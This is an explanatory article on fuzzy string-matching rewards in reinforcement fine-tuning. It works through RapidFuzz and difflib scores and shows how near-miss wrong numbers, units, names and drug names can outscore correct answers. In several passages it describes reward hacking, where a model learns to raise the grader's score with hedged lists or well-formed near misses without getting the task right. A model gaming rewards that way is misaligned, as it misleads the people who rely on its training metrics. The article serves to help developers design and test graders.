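# Fuzzy string matching as a reward in reinforcement fine-tuning: credit for near-miss answers and when to use exact checks

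## How graders steer reinforcement fine-tuning, and why services offer fuzzy matching

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains an existing language model further on a particular task. The model samples answers, a grader gives each one a score, usually between 0 and 1, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a fixed rule, a short program or a second language model. RFT suits tasks where someone can determine whether an answer is right. In April guidance for customers of its Foundry platform, Microsoft (2026) listed structured data extraction, accurate tool calls and the enforcement of business rules as good fits, and warned against using RFT for tone or style.

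The grader often compares the model's answer with a stored correct answer, called the reference. Suppose the task is to find the total value of a contract, the reference is "$1,250,000", and the model answers "$1,350,000". Only one of the ten characters differs, so a grader that measures how closely the characters match gives the answer 0.90, even though it is wrong by $100,000. If the model had written "$1.25 million", which is correct, the same grader would have given it about 0.3.

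This kind of grader is called a similarity grader, or fuzzy-match grader. "$1,350,000" is a near miss, meaning a wrong answer that differs from the reference by only a few characters or words. Fuzzy matching works well in search boxes and for merging address lists because a near match is usually what the person wanted. In RFT, however, the score is the only feedback the model gets.

### The training loop

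OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers who train the company's models on their own tasks, sets out a cycle of sampling, grading and updating. For the contract task it runs like this:

1. The service takes a prompt from the customer's dataset, here a contract and a question about its total value.
2. The model samples several answers to that prompt. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ.
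3. The grader compares each answer with the reference answer, which sits in the same row of the dataset.
4. The resulting score becomes the reward, the number that training tries to raise.
5. The service changes the model's weights so that high-reward answers become more likely and low-reward answers less likely.

The service then moves to the next prompts and continues until the data run out or the customer stops the job. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, and the loop moves the policy towards whatever earns reward.

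Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the correct answer, but RFT gives it only a score and never shows it the reference answer. If the grader gives 0.90 to a wrong total, the model is rewarded as though the total were nearly right, and nothing else in the training loop corrects the error.

OpenAI does not publish the details of the last step. The guide mentions only "policy-gradient updates", and Microsoft has used the same phrase for its own service. Policy-gradient methods raise or lower the probability of each sampled answer by an amount that depends on its reward. One common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Amazon's Bedrock service uses, compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. It computes an advantage for each one:

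A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the answer's own reward. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Take four sampled answers to the contract question, scored once by character similarity and once by an exact check that gives 1 for the right string and 0 for anything else:

| Answer | Similarity reward | Advantage | Exact reward | Advantage |
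|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,250,000 (right) | 1.00 | +1.15 | 1 | +1.73 |
| $1,350,000 | 0.90 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| $1,260,000 | 0.90 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| $4,870,000 | 0.70 | −1.61 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the exact check, only the correct total becomes more likely. With the similarity reward, the fourth answer pulls the mean down to 0.875, so the two near misses also score above average and the update makes these wrong totals slightly more likely. The correct total still gets five times as large a push as each near miss. In this group, the similarity reward mostly steers the model the right way, but how far that holds elsewhere depends on what else the model samples. Nobody outside OpenAI or Microsoft can work out the exact numbers for their services, but a higher score makes an answer more likely there too.

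This can lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to raise the grader's score without getting better at the task. OpenAI warns customers about this and tells them to inspect the model's behaviour before deployment. The main metrics of a training job may not reveal the problem, because the service calculates them with the customer's own grader. On the contract task, a model that always wrote a well-formed dollar amount with one wrong digit would have an average reward of 0.90 but an accuracy of zero. OpenAI's service also saves the model at intervals and keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average reward on the validation data, so a grader's mistakes also affect which checkpoints it keeps.

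### The graders on offer

OpenAI's *Graders* and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* offer customers nearly the same menu, down to the names of the settings.

The strictest grader is `string_check`, which returns 1 or 0. Its `eq` operation requires the answer to match the reference exactly, including capitalization. Two looser operations, `like` and `ilike`, require only that the answer contain the reference, and `ilike` ignores capitalization. OpenAI recommends `string_check` for simple pass-or-fail answers, such as a city name or "yes" or "no".

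The next grader, `text_similarity`, scores how close two texts are, using a measure the customer picks. Several of the measures (BLEU, METEOR and the ROUGE family) come from research on machine translation and summarization and count shared words or word sequences. Another, `fuzzy_match`, uses RapidFuzz, a programming library with many functions for comparing strings. These functions can score the same pair of strings differently, and neither company names the one it uses, which makes scores harder to reproduce.

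OpenAI suggests text similarity for open-ended responses, for example where experts have written reference answers a paragraph long. That advice is sensible, but the combined grader example in the same guide applies `fuzzy_match` to a person's name. The model has to output a name and an email address. The email must match exactly, the name gets a similarity score, and the reward is the average of the two. OpenAI explains that "we tolerate some misspellings on the name", but a character comparison can't tell a misspelling from another person's name. "Joan Doe" differs from "John Doe" by one character in eight, so it scores 0.875 on a plain character measure and, with the right email address, earns a total reward of 0.94. The example's pass threshold of 0.9 for the name doesn't appear to prevent this because, according to OpenAI, the name grader still contributes a score anywhere from 0 to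 1 to the average.

Combined graders, which both companies call multigraders, accept any formula built from basic arithmetic and functions such as `min` and `max`. An average lets a strong score on one field make up for a failure on another, while a product or a minimum does not.

Customers who want neither built-in comparison can write a Python grader, a function that receives the model's output and the row of training data and returns a number. OpenAI runs the function without network access and with a two-minute limit, and treats any error as a score of 0. The sandbox includes SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and several tools for parsing structured data, so a customer can convert "$1.25 million" and "$1,250,000" to the same number before comparing them. It also includes RapidFuzz, and OpenAI's worked example of a Python grader uses RapidFuzz's `WRatio` function to score "fuzzy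 wuzzy was a bear" against "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair". A developer who copies the example may end up with a similarity grader without having decided to use one.

The remaining option is to have another language model score answers according to written instructions. The model can recognize when differently worded answers mean the same thing, but using it costs more, and Microsoft notes that its scoring is nondeterministic.

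Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), by contrast has no built-in fuzzy match. According to AWS's launch post, *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer either supplies instructions for a judge model or writes reward code in Python, which runs in Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs on demand. The code receives the conversation and the reference answer and returns one overall reward, along with any separate measurements the customer wants to track. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* offers templates for checking mathematics and formats. It advises customers to give the best answer "a clearly higher score" and to keep scores "non-exploitable", but leaves them to decide whether 1.00 is clearly higher than 0.90.

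### Why partial credit is attractive

The advantage formula gives a reason to award partial credit. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the update favours no answer over another. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a model gets a hard contract right once in a hundred tries, and the service samples eight answers per prompt. All eight will be wrong about 92 percent of the time (0.99 to the eighth power). With an exact check, the model would learn nothing from those groups, but the customer would still pay for them.

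A sparse reward is given only for full success, while a dense reward also gives graded credit along the way. OpenAI's guides lean towards dense rewards. OpenAI tells customers that a model with a success rate of 0% cannot raise it through RFT, and that a model whose scores all sit at the minimum or the maximum will not benefit either. The first design tip in OpenAI's guide to graders is "Produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because a score that moves gradually as answers improve shows the optimizer which changes matter. Similarity scores seem to fit that description. The scores within a group of answers are rarely all equal, so even a group with no right answer produces some nonzero advantages. Training experiments can test whether those advantages lead to right answers in practice.

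A strict string comparison can reject a correct answer because of its formatting. For example, "$1,250,000.00" fails an `eq` check against "$1,250,000". Fuzzy matching gives such answers most of the credit. It also needs no code and runs quickly. OpenAI says that `string_check` and `text_similarity` are generally the fastest graders because they run right beside the training loop.

However, the argument for smooth scores assumes that the score rises as answers improve. Sharing more words with an expert's version is some evidence that a paragraph of prose is better, but it is much less clear that a contract total is better because it shares more characters with the correct one. A model that moves from "$4,870,000" to "$1,350,000" raises its score from 0.70 to 0.90. It may have read the right line of the contract and got a digit wrong, which is progress, or it may have picked up a different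 line that happens to contain a similar figure, which is not. The score is the same in both cases. OpenAI also asks that an RFT task be "guess-proof", so that lucky guesses do not earn higher rewards. A similarity grader makes this hard to achieve with numbers, because any seven-figure amount in the right format gets a good part of the reward for its dollar sign, commas and zeros.

Partial credit can come from grading parts of a task separately, rather than from string similarity. In OpenAI's main example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the reward comes from an exact check on a verdict of yes, no or needs review. The other half comes from a second model that grades the explanation on a five-step scale, from 0 for a made-up policy to 1 for a fully correct account. Microsoft similarly recommends giving credit across several dimensions, such as the outcome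 and the use of tools, as a defence against reward hacking. It shares OpenAI's concern about sparse rewards, warning that rewards which are "too sparse or too uniform" produce weak learning signals. Yet for an answer with one exact value, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, Microsoft says to use the simplest grader that works, a string match. For the contract total, that is better advice than the general tip about smooth scores, provided the model gets the total right often enough to earn some reward from an exact check.

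### Where the services stand in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026 and to customers without recent activity on July 2. Active customers can create no new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. But OpenAI offered RFT only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and scheduled both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), a news item from October 7, still gave the same dates, so OpenAI's customers have probably had no model to use for RFT since late October.

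Microsoft's service continues, with more restricted access. In May 2026, its documentation listed o4-mini as generally available for RFT and GPT-5 as in private preview, but on May 30 Microsoft (2026) made GPT-5 generally available to customers whose applications it approves. Under Microsoft's June retirement schedule, the o4-mini base model would retire on October 16, 2026, though existing customers could keep training it until at least April 16, 2027 and run their fine-tuned versions until October 16, 2027. The GPT-5 base model would retire on February 6, 2027. In November, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a public preview of Programmed Training, a newer option in which customers write the training loop and Microsoft runs the hardware.

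AWS has been adding models to its RFT services. Bedrock launched RFT in December 2025 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In February 2026 it added open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). By August, the supported models included Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the Chinese model Qwen3 32B (AWS, *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*). SageMaker AI, Amazon's broader machine-learning platform, added 12 open-weight models in March (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

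OpenAI is phasing out its ready-made `fuzzy_match` setting, while a growing number of places let customers write their own reward code. The scoring problem is the same in all of them. RapidFuzz is free and takes one line to call in a Lambda function or a custom training loop, and "$1,350,000" scores 0.90 there too.

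## How fuzzy-match scores are computed

Nearly every character-based fuzzy score starts from a count of the small edits that turn one string into another. Libraries differ in which edits they allow and which length they divide by, and they often reorder or delete part of the text before counting. These choices can change the score a lot. If the reference is "3.5" and the model answers "-3.5", one common setup gives 0.75 and another gives 1.00.

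### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A program finds it by solving the problem for the beginnings of the two strings and working up to the whole. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of string a and the first j characters of string b. Getting from i characters to nothing takes i deletions, and getting from nothing to j characters takes j insertions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

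- D(i−1, j) plus 1, for deleting a character from a;
- D(i, j−1) plus 1, for inserting a character from b;
- D(i−1, j−1) plus c, for keeping or substituting a character.

Here c is 0 if the i-th character of a equals the j-th character of b, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is a dose of "5 mg" and the model answers "5 mcg", which is a thousand times smaller. The reference runs down the side and the answer along the top:

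| | (empty) | 5 | space | m | c | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| space | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| m | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| g | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal stays at 0 through the first three characters because they match. In the bottom right cell, both strings end in "g", so c is 0 and the cell copies the value above and to its left. That value is the distance from "5 m" to "5 mc", which is 1 because the only edit needed is inserting the "c".

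This is the Wagner–Fischer algorithm. According to RapidFuzz's *Changelog* (2024), the library replaced it in 2021 with a faster method that works on many cells at once. Both methods compute the same distance.

### Two ways to turn the count into a score

One edit matters more in a four-character dose than in a paragraph, so a grader has to account for length. Levenshtein similarity divides the edit distance by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. If the four-character dose is one edit away from a five-character string, the similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

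The Indel ratio allows only insertions and deletions. Replacing a character then takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, which is why RapidFuzz describes the Indel distance as Levenshtein "with the weights 1,1,2". The ratio divides this distance by the two lengths added together and again subtracts from 1. There is an easier way to get the same number. Find the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of characters that occurs in both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed. Everything outside it has to be deleted from one string or inserted from the other, so the distance is |a| + |b| − 2·LCS, and

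Indel ratio = 2·LCS / (|a| + |b|)

All four characters of "5 mg" also appear in "5 mcg", so the ratio is 8/9, or 0.89. This is 0.09 higher than the score for the same wrong unit in the previous paragraph.

People mix the two up easily, and the library's own front page doesn't help. Its title is RapidFuzz's *Rapid fuzzy string matching in Python and C++ using the Levenshtein Distance*, yet the basic function, `fuzz.ratio`, returns the Indel ratio, as the function reference from RapidFuzz makes clear. The reference gives an example: "this is a test" and "this is a test!" score 96.55, which is 28/29 on a scale of 0 to 100. The Levenshtein similarity would be 14/15, or 93.3. (Graders divide RapidFuzz scores by 100 to get a reward.)

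The Indel ratio is never the lower of the two. How much higher it comes out depends on the kind of error:

| Error | Reference | Answer | Levenshtein similarity | Indel ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced | $1,250,000 | $1,350,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two digits swapped | $1,250,000 | $1,520,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| One digit added | 500 | 5000 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The grader's choice of measure matters when an answer has an extra or missing digit, but not when a digit is replaced. Leniency about extra or missing digits is a problem because one extra zero multiplies the value by ten.

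### Python's built-in alternative

Some training projects, including the software-repair project SWE-RL, have used Python's built-in comparison tool, *difflib*, as a reward. Peters gives its score as 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both strings. The formula resembles the Indel ratio, but *difflib* finds matches differently. It takes the longest unbroken block shared by the two strings, then repeats the search to the left and right of that block. The matches always form a common subsequence, though not always the longest one, so the score can be lower than the Indel ratio but never higher.

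The score can also change when the order of the strings is swapped. In Peters's example, comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, while comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. The longest shared block is a single letter either way, and the tool breaks the tie by choosing the letter that comes earliest in the first string. With "tide" first, it matches the "t", which is the last letter of "diet", so no later letters can match. With "diet" first, it matches the "d" and then the "e". The Indel ratio is 0.5 in both directions.

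If the second string has at least 200 characters, the tool by default treats very common characters as "junk" and stops using them to find matches. The cutoff is about 1 percent of the text, so in a 200-character passage it covers any character that occurs four or more times, which in English means the space and most of the common letters. A newer edition of Python's *difflib* documentation warns that this "can also cause pathological cases" and that swapping the strings may change the result, since only the second one is checked for junk. Setting `autojunk=False` turns the rule off, and a grader that compares paragraphs character by character should probably use that setting.

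Peters suggests 0.6 as a rule of thumb for a close match. A companion function uses the same cutoff to find close matches in a list of words. In the documentation's example, it searches Python's keywords for "accept" and returns "except". That is a reasonable suggestion for correcting a programmer's typing error, but accepting it as a match would be a bad way to grade an answer.

### Functions that ignore part of the text

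RapidFuzz also has several functions that build on `fuzz.ratio` but tolerate more differences between strings. They are meant for matching messy records, where a name may have extra words around it or its parts in a different order.

`partial_ratio` slides the shorter string along the longer one and returns the ratio for the best-matching stretch. "this is a test" and "this is a test!" score 100 because the exclamation mark lies outside that stretch. The function can find a correct answer inside a longer reply, but a reply that lists five possible totals, including the right one, also scores 100. It ignores which string is the reference, so the one-character answer "$" scores 100 against "$1,250,000". When the shorter string has more than 64 characters, RapidFuzz's documentation describes a faster search that may miss the best alignment, so scores on long answers can be slightly too low.

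`token_sort_ratio` splits both strings into words, sorts the words alphabetically and compares the results. In the library's example, "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" and "wuzzy fuzzy was a bear" score 90.9 with the plain ratio and 100 after sorting. "Boston to Denver" and "Denver to Boston" also score 100 after sorting.

`token_set_ratio` is the most lenient of these three when the strings share whole words. It also ignores repeated words, and it separates the words the strings share from the words left over in each. If the strings share at least one word and either string has nothing left over, the score is 100. The library's example is "fuzzy was a bear but not a dog" against "fuzzy was a bear". The same rule gives 100 to "not approved" when the reference is "approved", and to the word "the" when the reference is a paragraph containing "the".

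If both sides have words left over, the function makes three comparisons and returns the highest score. Bachmann and Cohen (2021), in *fuzz_impl.hpp*, the library's source code, show what they are:

1. the shared words plus one side's leftovers, against the shared words plus the other side's leftovers;
2. the shared words alone, against the shared words plus the first side's leftovers;
3. the shared words alone, against the shared words plus the second side's leftovers.

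This explains another of the library's examples, in which "fuzzy was a bear but not a dog" and "fuzzy was a bear but not a cat" score 92.3. The shared words, without the repeated "a", come to 24 characters including spaces, and adding "dog" and a space makes 28. Comparing the full sets of words gives 1 − 6/56, or 89.3. Comparing the shared words alone with the shared words plus "dog" gives 48/52, or 92.3, and the function returns the higher number. Replacing "cat" with "hippopotamus" would not change the score, because that word isn't used in the second calculation. The plain ratio for the original pair is 90, so the function, which is designed to tolerate differences, scores these conflicting sentences slightly higher than a simple character comparison does.

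OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* trains o4-mini to read a description of a patient and name the most likely outcome in one phrase. Its first grader gives a weight of 0.85 to `token_set_ratio` and 0.15 to an exact match. The stated reason is that clinicians phrase the same thing in several ways, and a model might write "gouty arthritis" where the reference has "gout". But `token_set_ratio` doesn't solve this problem. It splits strings on spaces and treats "gouty" and "gout" as different words, so the two answers share no words and the total reward for "gouty arthritis" is about 0.36. The answer "gout or sepsis" gets 0.85 because it contains the reference. "Withdrawal" would also get 0.85 if the reference were "thought withdrawal", a symptom of psychosis unrelated to drug withdrawal.

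### WRatio

`WRatio`, the function in OpenAI's sample Python grader, combines the others. It divides the length of the longer string by the length of the shorter one, uses the result to choose which functions to run, multiplies the lenient ones by a discount, and returns the highest score. Bachmann and Cohen set the bands and weights as follows:

| Longer length ÷ shorter length | Scores from which WRatio returns the highest |
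|---|---|
| Under 1.5 | `ratio`; 0.95 × `token_ratio` |
| From 1.5 to under 8 | `ratio`; 0.9 × `partial_ratio`; 0.855 × `partial_token_ratio` |
| 8 or more | `ratio`; 0.6 × `partial_ratio`; 0.57 × `partial_token_ratio` |

`token_ratio` is the higher of `token_sort_ratio` and `token_set_ratio`. `partial_token_ratio` does the same with partial matching, and it is 100 whenever the strings share a word. In the middle band, a single shared word therefore guarantees a score of at least 85.5. For example, if a contract's payment terms are "net 30 days" and the model answers "60 days from invoice", the answer scores at least 85.5 because both contain "days".

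The score also jumps when a pair moves from one band to another. In the library's example, "this is a test" has 14 characters and "this is a new test!!!" has 21, a length ratio of exactly 1.5, which puts the pair in the middle band with a score of 85.5. Without the three exclamation marks, the ratio drops to 1.29 and the pair moves to the first band. There, `token_set_ratio` gives 100 because every word of the shorter string is in the longer one, and the final score is 95. The boundaries have also changed. Release notes for the R edition of RapidFuzz record a fix to `WRatio` at a length ratio of exactly 8.0.

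OpenAI's sample pair is "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" and "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair". Their lengths are nearly equal, so the first band applies. The strings have 17 characters in common out of 22 and 23, which gives a plain ratio of 34/45. The discounted word comparison is lower, so the grader returns the plain ratio, 0.76, even though the two sentences have different meanings.

### Which function is behind `fuzzy_match`

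Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft names the function that the ready-made `fuzzy_match` setting uses. Both companies list version 3.10.1 of the library for custom Python graders, but that doesn't show which function the built-in setting calls. OpenAI's sample code uses `WRatio`, which is at most a hint that the setting does too.

A customer can narrow down which scoring function a grader uses by grading a pair of strings with known scores, such as "this is a test" and "this is a new test!!!". In RapidFuzz, this pair scores 80.0 with a plain ratio and 87.5 if the text is cleaned first. With `WRatio`, it scores 85.5 without cleaning and 95.0 with it. A second pair with its words reordered would help distinguish the plain ratio from the word-based functions.

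The name `fuzzy_match` does not identify a single algorithm outside these services either. In OpenJudge, a library of graders, `fuzzy_match` lets the user choose among `ratio`, `partial_ratio` and `token_sort_ratio`. In aiecs, a Python package with search tools, the function of that name defaults to Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items across the two sets.

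### What the preprocessor removes

RapidFuzz can clean strings with a function called `default_process` before comparing them. OpenAI's sample grader and its medical example both use it. Sometimes this helps a lot. In the library's example, "this is a word" and "THIS IS A WORD" score 21.4 without cleaning, because only the spaces match, and 100 with it.

Its documentation describes `default_process` as removing all non-alphanumeric characters. The code, which Bachmann (2022), in *utils py*, wrote in two lines, does something a little different. It replaces each character that isn't a letter, a digit or an underscore with a space, trims the ends, and converts the rest to lower case. The library also has a compiled version, and RapidFuzz's *test_utils.py* checks that both versions turn "C'est la vie" into "c est la vie". For numbers and units the consequences are bad:

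| Original | After `default_process` | Now identical to |
|---|---|---|
| -3.5 | 3 5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| €50 | 50 | $50 |
| 1.250 | 1 250 | 1,250 |
| 1/2 | 1 2 | 1.2 |
| <5 | 5 | >5 |

Each of these pairs scores 100 with a plain ratio after cleaning, so the grader gives the wrong answer the same score as the right one. Without cleaning, "-3.5" against "3.5" scores 0.86 on the Indel ratio and 0.75 on the Levenshtein similarity.

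A decimal point becomes a space, so the word-based functions treat "3.5" as two words, "3" and "5". `token_sort_ratio` ignores word order, so it gives 100 to "5.3" when the reference is "3.5". Commas also become spaces. If the reference is "$1,250,000" and the answer is "$250,000", they become "1 250 000" and "250 000". The answer's words are a subset of the reference's, so `token_set_ratio` gives 100 to an answer that is a million dollars too low. OpenAI's sample grader would give that answer 0.95.

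Cleaning turns an answer made only of symbols, such as "+" or "-", into an empty string. `fuzz.ratio` scores two empty strings as 100, so a positive test result and a negative one would match perfectly. `WRatio` returns 0 if either string is empty, so "+" would score 0 even when the reference is "+". Even without cleaning, `WRatio` would also give 0 to a correct answer when the field to extract is empty.

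Anyone who copies grader code should check its age, because old code can give different scores today. Before version 3.0.0, released in April 2023, `WRatio` and the functions that sort or compare words cleaned the text by default. Now they do so only on request. The `processor` setting accepts any function, so a grader author can supply one that ignores harmless differences in case but leaves signs, units and decimal points unchanged.

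### Why longer answers hide errors

Take a reference of n characters and an answer with one of them replaced. The Levenshtein distance is 1 and both strings have length n, so the similarity is 1 − 1/n. The longest common subsequence has n − 1 characters, so the Indel ratio is 2(n − 1)/2n, which is also 1 − 1/n. One wrong character therefore costs 1/n, whatever the character means:

| Reference length | Score with one character replaced |
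|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.995 |

An extra character costs 1/(n + 1) with the Levenshtein similarity and 1/(2n + 1) with the Indel ratio, about half as much.

The score thus depends more on the number of characters around an error than on the error itself. The contract total with one wrong digit scores 0.90 on its own. If the dataset stores its answers as full sentences, such as "The total contract value is $1,250,000.", and the model also answers in a full sentence, the reference grows to 39 characters and the same mistake scores 0.97, even though the task is otherwise unchanged.

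A fixed threshold doesn't solve this, because it allows more errors in longer references. RapidFuzz functions accept a `score_cutoff` and return 0 for any score below it. A cutoff of 0.9 allows one replaced character in a reference of 10 characters and 20 in a reference of 200. To catch one wrong digit in the longer reference, the cutoff would have to be above 0.995, which would also reject almost any harmless change of wording.

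### What each function forgives

| Function | What it ignores | Errors it therefore forgives |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein similarity | What a character means | A wrong digit in a long answer |
| `fuzz.ratio` (Indel ratio) | What a character means; it also charges less for added, missing and swapped characters | An extra zero, two swapped digits |
| `difflib` ratio | What a character means; in long texts, common characters when it looks for matches | Mostly the same errors as `fuzz.ratio`, though the score can depend on the order of the strings |
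| `partial_ratio` | Everything outside the best-fitting stretch of the longer string | A list of guesses, an answer cut short |
| `token_sort_ratio` | Word order | Origin and destination swapped |
| `token_set_ratio` | Word order, repetition, and extra words on one side | An added "not", a one-word answer, a list of guesses |
| `WRatio` | Whatever the most lenient function in its band ignores, at a discount of 5 to 43 percent | All of the above, depending on the two lengths |
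| `default_process`, before any of these | Capital letters, punctuation and symbols | A lost minus sign, percent sign or currency sign; a comma in place of a decimal point |

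## Testing a grader with wrong digits, units and names

A developer can find most of these faults in an afternoon, before paying for any training. For each of a few dozen reference answers, the developer writes some wrong answers that look like the reference and some right answers that don't, then scores them all. The grader fails if any wrong answer outscores a right answer to the same question.

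The answers have to belong to the same question because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A tie in score should also count as a failure, because training then treats the two answers alike.

### Writing the answers

The most useful wrong answers for testing a grader differ from the correct answer by a few characters but change its meaning a lot: one different digit, a lost minus sign, a decimal point one place over, a neighbouring unit, another person's name. A short script can generate the numeric ones. Wrong names work best when they come from the same document as the correct one, because a model that misreads a contract is more likely to return the other signatory than a person the contract doesn't mention. The set should also include answers that name two candidates, such as "hydroxyzine or hydralazine", to catch grading functions that ignore the text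 around a match.

The right answers should be ones a careful human marker would accept, such as a written-out date, an amount in millions or a synonym for a disease. In a specialist field, an expert has to confirm them.

The test should also include real model outputs. OpenAI advises customers to try a grader on the base model's answers, and optionally on invented ones, before training. Invented answers can expose flaws that the real ones don't, as OpenAI's own medical example shows. In the first run, o4-mini answered 100 questions, and a grader that combined `token_set_ratio` with an exact match gave an average score of 0.57. The code labels that average "accuracy", although only 16 answers matched the reference exactly. OpenAI prints five of the imperfect answers with their scores. "Gallstone ileus" gets 0.82 against "gall stone ileus", while "hypopituitarism" gets 0.48 against "pituitary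 adenoma" and "amygdala" gets 0.18 against "hippocampus". The grader would have passed a test limited to those five, because the right answers happen to be spelled like the reference and the wrong ones aren't.

With a custom Python grader, the whole test can run on a laptop. For the built-in `fuzzy_match`, OpenAI's API has a call that runs a grader on one answer at a time. According to OpenAI, the call returns the final reward and, for a combined grader, the score from each part.

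### What the two basic measures give

Here are eight references scored with Levenshtein similarity and the Indel ratio, without any cleaning of the text:

| Reference | Wrong answer | Levenshtein | Indel | Right answer | Levenshtein | Indel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-03-14 | 2024-03-15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | March 14, 2024 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| $1,250,000 | $1,350,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | $1.25 million | 0.31 | 0.35 |
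| -3.5 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | (3.5) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 12.5% | 1.25% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 mg | 5 mcg | 0.80 | 0.89 | 5 milligrams | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| John Doe | John Roe | 0.875 | 0.875 | Doe, John | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| hydroxyzine | hydralazine | 0.73 | 0.73 | hydroxyzine hydrochloride | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| beta-thalassemia major | beta-thalassemia minor | 0.91 | 0.91 | Cooley's anemia | 0.23 | 0.32 |

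Both measures fail on every row. The wrong date shares nine of its ten characters with the reference. The longest sequence of characters that the written-out date shares with the reference, in order, is "2024", so its Indel ratio is 2 × 4 / (10 + 14), or 0.33. "Doe, John" shares "John" with its reference and scores slightly higher, at 2 × 4 / (8 + 9), or 0.47. The "(3.5)" in the third row is accounting notation for −3.5.

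The errors in the last two rows have the most serious consequences. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine and hydralazine lowers blood pressure, but the names share eight of their eleven letters, "hydr" and "zine". Beta-thalassemia major leaves patients dependent on blood transfusions, while the minor form is largely harmless. The names of the two forms differ in only two of their 22 characters. Cooley's anemia is an older name for the major form.

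OpenAI's medical guide also treats "valproic acid" as equivalent to the reference "valproate", although the Levenshtein similarity of the two strings is only 0.54, compared with 0.91 for the wrong disease in the thalassemia pair. Both pairs appear as worked examples in the instructions for a judge model, which has to estimate the character similarity itself. The examples wrongly put the similarities at about 0.83 and 0.82, making the two pairs look equally close. This error has little effect on the grader's score because character similarity makes up only a tenth of it and medical meaning makes up the rest. With the correct similarities, the grader would rank the right drug well above the wrong disease, at 0.95 to 0.50.

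A more lenient function changes some of the results. `WRatio` with text cleaning, the combination in OpenAI's sample Python grader, sorts the words and so gives "Doe, John" 0.95, above "John Roe" at 0.875. It also gives "hydroxyzine hydrochloride" 0.90, above hydralazine's 0.73. But "hydroxyzine or hydralazine" also gets 0.90, so the drug row still fails once the test includes a hedged answer that names both drugs. The other six rows fail even without such an answer. The written-out date rises to 0.78 but stays below the wrong date's 0.90, and "5 milligrams" scores 0.855, below "5 mcg" at 0.89. On the row with the negative number, cleaning removes the minus sign and the brackets, so both answers score 1.00.

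The prompt should specify the answer format, because when the model reliably follows it, the right answer scores 1.00 and the reversals disappear. An answer that breaks the format, such as "March 14, 2024" when the prompt specifies year-month-day, should perhaps lose some credit. But specifying a format doesn't help with synonyms, and formats are rarely as strict as the people who write them think. An instruction to give the total in dollars allows "$1,250,000.00", whose Indel ratio is 0.87, below the 0.90 for a total that is wrong by $100,000. Even with a perfect format, the wrong date still scores 0.90.

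### The name-and-email grader

OpenAI's name-and-email grader does badly on the same test. The wrong name "John Roe" earns 0.94 with the right email address, as "Joan Doe" did earlier. If the name grader uses the plain Indel ratio, "Jane Doe" earns 0.88, while the correct "Doe, John" earns only 0.74.

The example is meant to tolerate misspellings, so a fair test should include one, such as "Jhon Doe" for "John Doe". "Jhon Doe" has an Indel ratio of 0.875, the same as "John Roe", who is a different person. Its Levenshtein similarity is 0.75, because swapping two letters counts as two edits, so on that measure the misspelled right name ranks below the wrong name.

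The exact check on the email caps the score at 0.50 when a model gets the address wrong, which helps because the address may be what identifies the person in a contact list. But the fuzzy half of the score fails to grade names correctly, which is its purpose.

### Why a cut-off doesn't help

Giving credit only to answers that reach a cut-off score separates right from wrong perfectly only if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. If even one wrong answer scores as high as a right one, any cut-off will credit the wrong answer (a false positive), reject the right one (a false negative), or both. Raising the cut-off can reduce false positives but may add false negatives, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

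For the eight rows above, using the Indel ratio:

| Cut-off | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 0.50 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 0.70 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
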